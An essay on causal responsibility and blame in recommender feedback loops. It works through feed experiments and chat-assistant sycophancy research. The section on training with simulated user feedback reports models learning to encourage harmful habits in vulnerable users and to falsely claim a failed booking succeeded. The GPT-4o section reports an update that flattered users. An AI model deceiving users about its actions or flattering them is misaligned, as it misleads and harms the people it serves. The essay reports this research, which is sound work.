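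In one case, the film *Mary Poppins* ranked 15th for a user and so missed a list of ten. One of the routes had never proposed the film, and switching off that route alone made no difference. Switching off three other routes instead didn't bring the film into the list either. But when the researchers switched off all four, the film rose to sixth, because the first route had been supporting competing films. Fewer than three other changes would not have made that route decisive, so its degree of responsibility was 1/4.

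Li, Luo and colleagues examined 258,809 cases in which an item either appeared or didn't appear on a user's list. Between 4 and 16 per cent of cases had at least one responsible part, depending on the data and the method of merging. Over 92 per cent of the time, a responsible part became decisive only after other parts had changed, so an auditor who switched off one part at a time would have missed it. Shapley values were a poor substitute, because when an item was missing from a list and some part was responsible, the part with the highest Shapley value was responsible in only 25 to 61 per cent of cases.

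The auditor must first write what the researchers call an accountability contract, which specifies the disputed item, the parts under examination, one alternative setting for each part, and the stages of the system to rerun. Li, Luo and colleagues point out that an auditor who changes the contract is answering a different question, so the choice of baseline matters inside the recommender too.

Such an audit might show that a particular route put a particular diet video in the woman's feed in April. It couldn't show whether she was responsible, because it considers only parts of the system as possible causes and treats her history as a fixed input. Li, Luo and colleagues make no claims about blame or liability, and their results come from a reconstruction rather than a live platform.

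If an auditor added the woman's January choices to the contract as one more thing to change, the auditor would have to know how she would have reacted to a different feed to rerun the later stages. Her reaction depends on $m$, which the recommender's records don't contain and which researchers can estimate only by studying people.

### Blame without a percentage

Someone who blames the company can reply that it can be at fault even if no one can say what share of the harm it caused. Most harms have several causes. If a speeding driver hits a pedestrian who stepped out without looking, we can criticise the driver without calculating what share of the injury each caused. We can ask who was in control, what they could have foreseen and how hard the accident would have been to prevent. Courts sometimes do need numbers to divide damages, which a later section covers.

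Chockler and Halpern define an agent's "degree of blame" as the degree of responsibility the agent should expect to have, given what it knows before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A company that launches a feed is in a similar position if it knows that a few viewers will react badly but doesn't know which ones.

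Ignorance isn't always an excuse. A doctor may not know that a drug is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure, but if the risk is well documented, we can judge the doctor by what a competent doctor would have known. In the same way, we can judge a company by what it would have learned by studying its diet videos.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions an agent could have taken, and they acknowledge that moral judgement seems to need both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add them. Let $a$ be what the agent did and $a'$ an alternative. Let $\delta$ be how much more likely the harm was under $a$ than under $a'$, or zero if it was no more likely. If $c$ is the cost of an action, the agent's blameworthiness relative to that alternative is

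$$\delta \times \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\,0)}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less cost excuses the agent. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value across the alternatives. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, $\delta$ is 1, but the cost is so high that Bob deserves little or no blame.

We can apply the formula to the company with invented figures. Suppose 3 per cent of viewers with the woman's history become ill on the current feed. A cap on diet videos would reduce this to 1 per cent at an extra cost of 1, and a chronological feed would reduce it to 0.5 per cent at an extra cost of 8. If $N$ is 10, the company's blameworthiness is 0.018 relative to the cap and 0.005 relative to the chronological feed. The higher figure is its degree of blameworthiness, so it deserves blame for failing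 to introduce the cap. The figure is small because it concerns one viewer, who would probably have stayed well even without the cap. Among 10,000 such viewers, the cap would have prevented about 200 illnesses.

The woman's blameworthiness can be close to zero even though her watching was a but-for cause. When she finished a few weight-loss videos in January, she had little reason to think they might make her ill by autumn, and she couldn't see how the feed was responding to her. Her $\delta$ was therefore tiny, given reasonable beliefs. The company's blameworthiness doesn't depend on hers, so there is no total blame to divide between them.

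Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also say, roughly, that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. By this definition, a company did not intend to change viewers' tastes if it would have run the same feed even without that effect. A company that adopted long-horizon training only because it would make viewers more attached did intend the attachment, though not necessarily anybody's illness.

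When many people contribute to a harm, each can still have little blame under this formula. If a fisherman has good reason to expect everyone else to overfish, his own restraint would probably not save the stock, so his blameworthiness is low. The same is true of every other fisherman, although the group could have prevented the collapse and its joint blameworthiness is close to 1. The companies behind several apps with similar feeds could each use this defence against the woman's family. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that Chockler and Halpern's measures may help divide a group's blame among its members, but say that this needs further research.

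The reply therefore succeeds against a company that says it can't be blamed until somebody calculates its share. Blaming the company still requires causal evidence, because $\delta$ is a difference between two probabilities of harm, and somebody has to estimate both. If the current feed was no more likely to make viewers ill than any alternative the company had, $\delta$ is zero, and the company deserves no blame for the illness, however carelessly it behaved.

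## What have experiments on real platforms found?

To compare how likely the woman is to fall ill on her actual feed and on another, researchers would have to observe her on both during the same spring. They can't, so they compare groups of similar people, or several copies of one person's viewing history. Most of this work concerns politics, and none of the experiments described here measured an illness, but they show how parts of the loop behave when the company, its model and its users are real.

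A typical experiment tests one of the loop's three links (clicks shape the feed, the feed shapes thoughts, and thoughts shape clicks) and holds the other two fixed, so its result depends a good deal on what it holds fixed.

### Bots that copy real viewers

For years, researchers studied YouTube's recommendations in two ways. In audits, bots or people clicked on recommendations by a fixed rule and recorded what came up. The recommendations were often ideologically biased, but an audit doesn't show what a person would have watched without them. In panel studies, researchers tracked what real people watched for months and found that their viewing of radical videos did not, on average, increase. These studies don't show what YouTube offered the viewers.

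Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two. They took viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 American desktop users, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022, and chose 125 to copy. Of these, 93 came from viewers of far-right channels and 32 from viewers of centrist ones. For each history, four bots with their own Google accounts watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then went on copying the real person for another 60 videos. The other three each followed a rule:

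- play the first video in the sidebar
- play a random video from the top 30 in the sidebar
- play a random video from the top 15 on the homepage

The researchers scored every video by the political leaning of its channel and subtracted:

$$\text{preference} = \text{what the person watched} - \text{what the rule-following bot watched}.$$

If the person's videos were more partisan than the bot's, the study attributed the difference to the person's own choice. If the bot's were more partisan, the study attributed the difference to the recommender pushing the viewer towards the extremes.

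On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the people they had copied. The baseline gap was 0.029 for the first sidebar video, 0.016 for a random sidebar video and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale where videos typically differ from the average by about 0.08. The gap was small for centrist viewers and widened with each far-right video in the copied history. It also widened when the history ended in a run of far-right videos. The researchers took such a run as a sign that the viewer's taste had changed.

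In a further test, bots copied a far-right history for 30 videos and then switched to a centrist person's history. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. When the far-right history was 120 videos long, the homepage took longer to adjust, but the sidebar didn't. A data loop can weaken quickly once a viewer watches something else. However, these bots were programmed to switch, and a viewer whose tastes had shifted might never switch.

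### What the subtraction leaves out

Hosseinmardi and colleagues describe the viewers' preferences as exogenous, meaning they come from outside the system. The experiment can't test this assumption, because each copied history comes from someone who had already been using YouTube.

Suppose dieting videos made up 10 per cent of what the woman watched in January and 60 per cent in April. If researchers gave a bot her April history and let it follow the app's recommendations, perhaps 45 per cent of the videos it watched would be about dieting. The researchers would subtract the bot's share from hers, attribute the 15-point difference to her, and conclude that the app was moderating her viewing. That could be correct about the next 60 videos even if the app had caused most of the rise since January.

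The person's side of the subtraction also includes the recommender's influence, since real people find many of their videos through recommendations. Suppose three of the 30 videos in the sidebar are about dieting. A bot that picks at random plays one of them a tenth of the time. The woman picks one every time, and the method counts the whole difference as her preference, even though she couldn't have picked any if the sidebar had offered none. The difference depends on both her selectiveness and what the feed offers, which combine much as $m$ and $k$ do in the one-user equation.

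The bots have no opinions that a video could change, so the experiment can't show how the feed affects what people think. It is still good evidence against one version of the strong claim, that YouTube's recommendations alone lead viewers to extremes, whatever the viewers are like. That evidence applies to early 2023. YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019, which it says cut the watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70 per cent, and nobody can now rerun the test on the older system. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, which may have affected how the recommender responded.

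### Engagement ranking against the newest posts

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* audited Twitter by comparing what ranking by engagement shows people with what they would see from the accounts they follow. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked timeline and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated the tweets in random order. Both sets were collected at the same moment, so the user's followed accounts and mood were the same for both.

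The researchers reported each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings typically vary. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest ones (by 0.47 standard deviations, and 0.75 among political tweets) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06, but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 lower than the newest ones.

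This is direct evidence that the ranking, and not just the choice of accounts, made the timeline angrier. Users rated each tweet just after reading it, so the ratings don't measure whether anybody felt differently a week later. The comparison timeline, made up of the newest tweets from followed accounts, also reflected years of ranking, because people tend to follow accounts that appear in their timelines and those who post learn what the algorithm promotes.

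The researchers also rebuilt each timeline from the tweets that the user said they wanted. The new timelines contained less anger and partisanship, but mainly because they had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A company that replaced engagement with users' stated wishes might therefore reduce anger and partisanship in feeds but also show users less from the other side.

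### Taking the algorithm away at Meta

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a feed changes opinions over months. During the 2020 American election, the researchers worked with Meta to show some consenting Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first for three months, while a control group kept the default algorithm.

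People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends. But their opinions on the issues did not change significantly, nor did their affective polarization (hostility towards the opposing party).

The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, and for part of that time it compared the chronological feed with a control feed whose algorithm Meta had temporarily changed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the election to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a critique of research partnerships with platforms, adds that none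 of the original publications explicitly mentioned these changes.

We can roughly estimate how much the emergency changes affected the result. Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other Meta data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24 per cent after 3 November. If the emergency changes caused that entire fall and had applied throughout the experiment, the share under the ordinary algorithm would have been about 22 per cent lower than in the chronological feed. But they could have applied for only a little over half of the experiment, so the figure would be between 22 and 41 per cent. This estimate is only a guide because the two teams measured untrustworthiness differently.

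The dispute has less bearing on opinions. It means that Guess and colleagues' finding of no change applies to a comparison with a feed that most users don't usually see, but it isn't evidence that the ordinary feed changed opinions.

### Removing or moving particular posts

A chronological feed changes many things at once, and the effects of some changes may cancel out. In the Meta experiment, people given a chronological feed saw less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources. Other experiments alter only one kind of post.

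In a study published in July 2026, Olivier Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed posts by repeat sources of falsehoods from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers on Facebook and Instagram for three months around the same election. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), describes the results in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Exposure to these sources fell by about 70 per cent, but none of the ten outcomes on each platform, including belief in false claims and polarization, changed measurably.

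Rizoiu calls it good science but thinks companies may use it to claim too much. On Facebook, the treatment removed about three of the 250 posts a person saw each day. It could remove only posts from sources that Meta's fact-checkers had caught at least twice, and the control feed was again the cleaned-up one. These sources supplied 1.1 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw, but about 60 per cent of the political and social content from pages and groups seen by the most exposed 2.5 per cent of users. If the volunteers resembled users in general, only about 400 of them were in that group, so the study could easily have missed an effect on them.

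Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did find an effect. Without the platform's help, they used a browser extension to reorder the feed on X (formerly Twitter) before the user saw it. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts that expressed at least four.

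The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. The extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days. It then pushed flagged posts far down the feed for some users, which cut their exposure to those posts by 91 per cent relative to a control group. For others it added flagged posts, which raised exposure by 23 per cent. Users rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100.

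| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth, when asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, when asked within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, when asked within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Two points out of 100 is a small change, and the uncertainty range for the first figure is about 0.2 to 4.1. The researchers equate the change with about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in America. The effects on anger and sadness were gone by the final survey.

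The experiments at Meta and on X are hard to compare directly because they took place on different platforms in different years. The treatments also differed in strength. The intervention on X removed nearly all flagged posts, which had made up 10.6 per cent of users' feeds, whereas Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed about 1 per cent of posts on Facebook.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. The study was too small to rule out a slight drop, but it suggests that X could have shown less of this material without losing much engagement. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, a company has less of an excuse for a harm if it would have lost little by avoiding it.

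### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All the experiments that took an algorithm away began with people who were used to it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested what happens when people start using one. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned every participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for seven weeks. 4,965 people finished.

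This produced two experiments. The first included 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed and compared those who switched to the algorithm with those who stayed. The second included 3,759 people who started on the algorithm and compared those who switched it off with those who kept it. The table shows the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
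|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 | −0.01 |

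Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except partisanship and polarization, while switching it off had no significant effect on any. For example, about 25 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm called the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

The effects of switching on and switching off probably differ, although a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other don't prove this by themselves. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the combined attitude score would have fallen by about 0.12. The estimate for switching off is slightly above zero, and its margin of error, calculated from the published figures, extends down only to about −0.03. The group that switched off was also three times as large, so a small sample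 is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect.

Gauthier and colleagues think follow lists help explain the difference. X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations than the chronological feed did, and people who switched to it started following conservative activists. An account stays on a follow list until the user removes it, and people who switched the algorithm off didn't significantly change whom they followed. The researchers also worked out what each person's chronological feed would have contained at the end of the seven weeks. The share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent that time on the algorithm than for those who had not.

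Switching the algorithm off therefore leaves part of its influence in place, because users still see the accounts they follow. This also fits with an earlier experiment in which people became less polarized after leaving Facebook in 2018, since someone who deactivates their account stops seeing the accounts they follow too.

Follow lists may not be the whole explanation. Nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so the researchers compared different people to infer that its effects persist. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also react to political posts differently from people who hadn't. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues say they can't rule out differences in personality. Follow lists may also have changed alongside people's opinions without causing those opinions to change.

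Opinions can outlast a feed even if nobody follows anyone new. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) compare experiments that remove an algorithm with asking long-time users of the language app Duolingo to stop for a week. They would still speak the language, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. This is called hysteresis, when removing a cause doesn't return a system to its earlier state. In the one-user equation, it appears when $d$ is small. If taste fades by 1 per cent a week, seven weeks without the feed lower it by only about 7 per cent, regardless of how much of it the feed created.

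Switching a system off is therefore a poor substitute for the but-for test, which depends on what would have happened if the woman had never had the adaptive feed. If researchers had moved her to a chronological feed in June and she had kept watching diet videos, the company could not have concluded that its algorithm played no part.

The effects on X also seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views largely unaffected, although the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for both groups. The sample was too small to establish this difference firmly. If the difference is real, the same system changed some people and left others much as they were, which is not what we would expect if the strong claim against the model were true.

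### What random assignment of individuals misses

Random assignment gives a fair comparison between two groups of people, but it only shows the effect of what differs between them, and several parts of the loop are the same for both.

A platform retrains its model on the behaviour of all its users, and the participants in an experiment are a tiny fraction of them. If the woman's change of taste altered the model, the control group would get the altered model too. An experiment on a few thousand people therefore measures how the current model affects them, but not how the model and the whole population would change each other over repeated rounds of retraining.

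People who make videos respond to the audience as a whole. If an experiment gives one viewer in 10,000 a feed without extreme diet videos, creators have no reason to make fewer of them, and viewers with and without that feed still choose from the same supply of videos. If everyone got that feed, the supply would probably change.

Someone on a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and shared. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect that such spillovers usually make an effect look smaller than it is. In a Facebook experiment, a message showing some users that their friends had voted produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 by spreading through friends. A researcher who compared only users who saw the message with users who didn't would have missed most of the effect.

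Short experiments can miss effects that grow over years or reverse. A two-week study of people who had just quit smoking would find them irritable and heavier, and might suggest that cigarettes are good for them. Seven weeks or three months is short compared with the time over which people form political views, or the months between the woman's first diet videos and her illness.

These experiments can miss harms that are large but rare. Suppose an algorithm makes one viewer in a thousand ill. About 600 of the 1,206 people who began on X's chronological feed switched to the algorithm, so we would expect fewer than one case among them. At the same rate, we would expect 231,000 cases among the 231 million adult Facebook accounts that Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues counted in the United States. Averages can also hide these harms. If a feed moves one person in a hundred by a full standard deviation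 and has no effect on the rest, the average effect is 0.01 standard deviations, far too small for any of these experiments to detect.

Researchers can partly address this by assigning whole groups of connected people to the same feed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that platforms have long used this method to test their own products, while the academic studies with Meta assigned individuals. But assigning 5,000 people in 100 groups gives a much less precise estimate than assigning them individually. Even with group assignment, neither the creators nor the main training data would change much.

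Another approach is to estimate how a whole network would behave. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) finds that a chronological feed would make an online debate less segregated, even though Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on individuals' polarization. People would engage less on average but spread their attention more evenly over the leaders they already follow, so the debate could become less divided without anyone becoming less hostile. The result relies on a reconstruction of what people would have seen, so it needs more assumptions than a field experiment.

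Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that experiments of this kind will usually underestimate the effects of social media, though they accept that some could overestimate them. Their conclusion is a good reason not to treat a null result as proof of safety, but it isn't evidence that the missed effects are large, because an experiment that would miss a large effect gives the same null result when there is no effect.

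Results also go out of date. Tucker and Allen, in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, warn that changes to a platform may invalidate earlier findings. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, so it could no longer run Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues' treatment there.

### Has anyone measured the whole loop?

None of these experiments followed the same users through all three links.

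| Study | Do clicks change the feed? | Does the feed change the person? | Does the changed person click differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Tested with bots | Not tested | Inferred from viewing histories |
| *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* | Compared two rankings at one moment | Measured reactions to single tweets | Not tested |
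| Guess and colleagues | Not tested | Tested over three months | Measured activity, but found no change of opinion to trace it to |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Researchers set part of the ranking | Tested over one week | Found no significant change in engagement |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Partly, through followed accounts | Tested over seven weeks | Partly, through followed accounts |

Gauthier and colleagues came closest to tracing how a feed changes its users. They measured opinions, followed accounts and the contents of feeds, and found that the algorithm altered all three. But they took the final measurements at about the same time, and only 599 people supplied their feeds at the end. It is therefore unclear whether users followed activists because their opinions had changed, or the reverse. Users might also have followed activists just because the accounts kept appearing, in which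 case the feed changed their behaviour without first changing their beliefs.

To tell these apart, researchers would have to ask the same people about their views every week or two, record what they saw and did in between, and check whether their opinions changed before their clicks did. They would also need to vary how the feed responds to those clicks, for example by letting one group's feed adapt as usual and keeping another group's fixed at its January settings. If the first group's opinions moved further, the adaptation would have caused the difference, which is what people usually suspect when they say an algorithm drew someone in.

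## Do chat assistants change the users they learn from?

A feed selects from things other people have made, whereas a chat assistant writes its own replies. Suppose that in May the woman in the invented case starts talking to an assistant about her diet. Her sister thinks she is overdoing the diet, and the woman asks the assistant whether her sister is being unfair. The assistant replies that her frustration makes sense and that her sister sounds controlling. By July the woman takes most of her worries to the assistant and few to her sister.

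Her sister might say that the assistant learned what the woman wanted to hear and then changed her by saying it. Experiments can test whether such replies change people. The meaning of "learned" is less clear, because it could refer to any of three processes, two of which leave the model unchanged.

### Three loops at different speeds

We can write the way an assistant produces its reply $y_t$ as

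$$y_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid c_t, m).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), $c_t$ is the text of the conversation so far, and $m$ is whatever the system has stored from earlier sessions. Together they determine the probability of each possible reply.

Within one conversation, $c_t$ grows while the weights stay fixed. The woman writes that her sister is controlling, the assistant agrees, and both remarks become part of the text that shapes the next reply.

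Across sessions, $m$ can change too. An assistant with memory might store a note that the woman's sister doesn't support her, then bring that assumption into a conversation about holiday plans. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) point out in *The User-In-Context Framework* that users of such a chatbot are responding partly to a version of it that their own earlier exchanges helped create, so the chatbot a user has at the 500th exchange is different from the one she had at the 10th.

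Each new model version has a different $\theta$. The woman presses the thumbs-up button, the company collects her rating along with those of many other users, and engineers use the ratings to train the next model.

| Loop | What changes in the system | Whose behaviour changes it | What undoes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a conversation | The text so far | This user's | Starting a new conversation |
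| Across sessions | Stored memories | This user's | Deleting the memories |
| Across model versions | The weights | That of everyone whose feedback the company uses | Retraining, or restoring an older version |

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) separates the same three processes and doesn't assume that every conversation updates an assistant's weights.

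In the two faster loops, the woman may be talking to the same model the company released, even if memory has changed the deployed system. In the slowest loop the model does change, but her own ratings contribute very little to that change, so an assistant may flatter her because other users liked flattery.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the slowest loop with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In each round, the model answered the users, a second language model simulated their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training made answers like the approved ones more likely. The next round used the retrained model.

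In one setting, users wanted to give in to habits such as drug use or theft and approved of replies that supported this. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage the habits. In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

Most real users probably wouldn't reward encouragement of a harmful habit, so the researchers repeated the first test with a population in which only 2 per cent of users did. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. It distinguished the two groups by background information in the conversation, even when that information didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

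The model answered only once in each of these conversations, so training didn't have to reward long-term planning. The model gained by finding users who would already approve of bad advice. Those users had the same weaknesses in the last round as in the first, so the experiment shows only that a model can adapt to its users, which isn't evidence that it changes them.

Williams and colleagues also tried two safeguards. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up 75 per cent of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but unreliably. In the booking test, filtering stopped the lying, but the model instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

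Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) often missed the harmful behaviour. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples could improve the scores without reducing the harmful advice.

This 2024 work used simulated users and models of up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues admit that some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic, but argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real users would approve of harmful replies. Later evidence from deployed assistants supports that premise, but doesn't show whether training has taught those assistants to target such users.

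### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Staff changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

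OpenAI trains such a model by scoring its replies with several reward signals and making high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in an early assessment OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. It thought users' ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable replies.

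This is good evidence that the model changed, since users got more balanced replies when OpenAI restored the old version. It is weaker evidence that the ratings were responsible, because OpenAI reports no test in which it retrained the model without the ratings. If the combination of changes mattered, removing any one change might or might not have prevented the problem.

OpenAI's release process was also at fault. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and the company had no release test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of these results and later called this the wrong decision.

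The episode doesn't establish that anyone's beliefs or preferences changed. Ratings measure what people liked at the time, and users had the update for only a few days. OpenAI was well placed to find out more because it had already run an A/B test, which normally assigns users to different versions at random. The company's A/B tests measured ratings, preferences and usage. If staff had also asked both groups about a disagreement in their lives, before and after the test, they could have tested the model's effect on users as well as the model itself.

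In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, but an assistant trained for long-term satisfaction can still be rewarded for soothing a user's worries, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Alice.

### From people to a machine and back

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) passed a bias from people to an AI system and then to other people. Fifty participants saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but participants called 53 per cent of them sad. An image classifier trained on these answers called 65 per cent of new arrays sad.

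A new group then worked with the classifier. Before seeing any of its answers, they called 49.9 per cent of arrays sad. In each of the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their own. Their first answers became more biased, averaging 56.3 per cent sad over these trials and reaching 61.4 per cent in the last block. When other people's answers replaced the classifier's, the bias didn't grow.

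The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels tilted three points towards "sad", it showed the same three-point tilt. When they trained it on random labels with that tilt, it called every array sad, since nothing else in the data helped it predict the answers. The amplification therefore came partly from the training data.

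Participants picked up less of the bias from the same outputs when the researchers told them that the classifier's answers came from another person. A company chooses such labels when it designs the interface, and it can do so without changing the model.

The experiment did not complete the loop, because the second group's answers were never used to train another classifier. It also tested quick judgements of faces, which are very different from advice about a sister.

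### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied advice about conflicts by giving 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum. The forum's readers had voted that each poster was in the wrong, but on average the models' replies contradicted that verdict in 51 per cent of cases.

In a randomised experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds. They were assigned either a sycophantic version, which endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, or a version that endorsed them less often. On seven-point scales, users of the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the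 assistant more, thought its answers were better and were more willing to use it again. An expanded version of the paper, published in *Science* in 2026, covers three experiments with 2,405 people and also reports that people were less willing to repair a conflict after a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant.

Participants reported these intentions straight after talking to the assistant, and some may have apologised the next day anyway. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. They asked those with an assistant to discuss personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks.

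All three assistants used the same underlying model, and each conversation began with no record of earlier ones. Neither of the two slower loops was running, so any effect that built up across sessions had to build up in the users.

On a seven-point scale, people with the sycophantic assistant came 0.37 points closer than the neutral group to preferring it over friends and family for advice. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), though this was an exploratory measure. They didn't measurably spend less time with other people or feel less understood by them. They felt increasingly understood by the assistant over the three weeks, even though it remembered nothing about them.

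These average effects are small. The trial had only about 340 people in each group, so, like the platform experiments, it could easily have missed rare but serious harms. The effects on the main outcomes weren't noticeably larger among people with weaker social networks, which counts against the idea that only isolated people respond to flattery, at least when the effects are this mild.

Compton and Nagendran (2026), in *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent*, suggest how such changes might happen. People learn how they affect others because others' reactions vary with what they do. If an assistant approves both when the woman apologises to her sister and when she insults her, its approval can't help her learn which works better. This is an argument rather than a finding, and the evidence on related mechanisms is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies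 were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. But in an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single sycophantic conversation didn't make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three styles, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. If companies train on choices like these, the next model may be more sycophantic. Neither research team followed anyone through that whole cycle.

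### What happens in real conversations

Outside experiments, users choose their own topics and can stop whenever they like. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really hers, or act in ways that didn't fit her values.

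Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those on software development. The researchers also found signs that users had already adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. Some users, for example, had sent a message the assistant wrote and then said it didn't sound like them.

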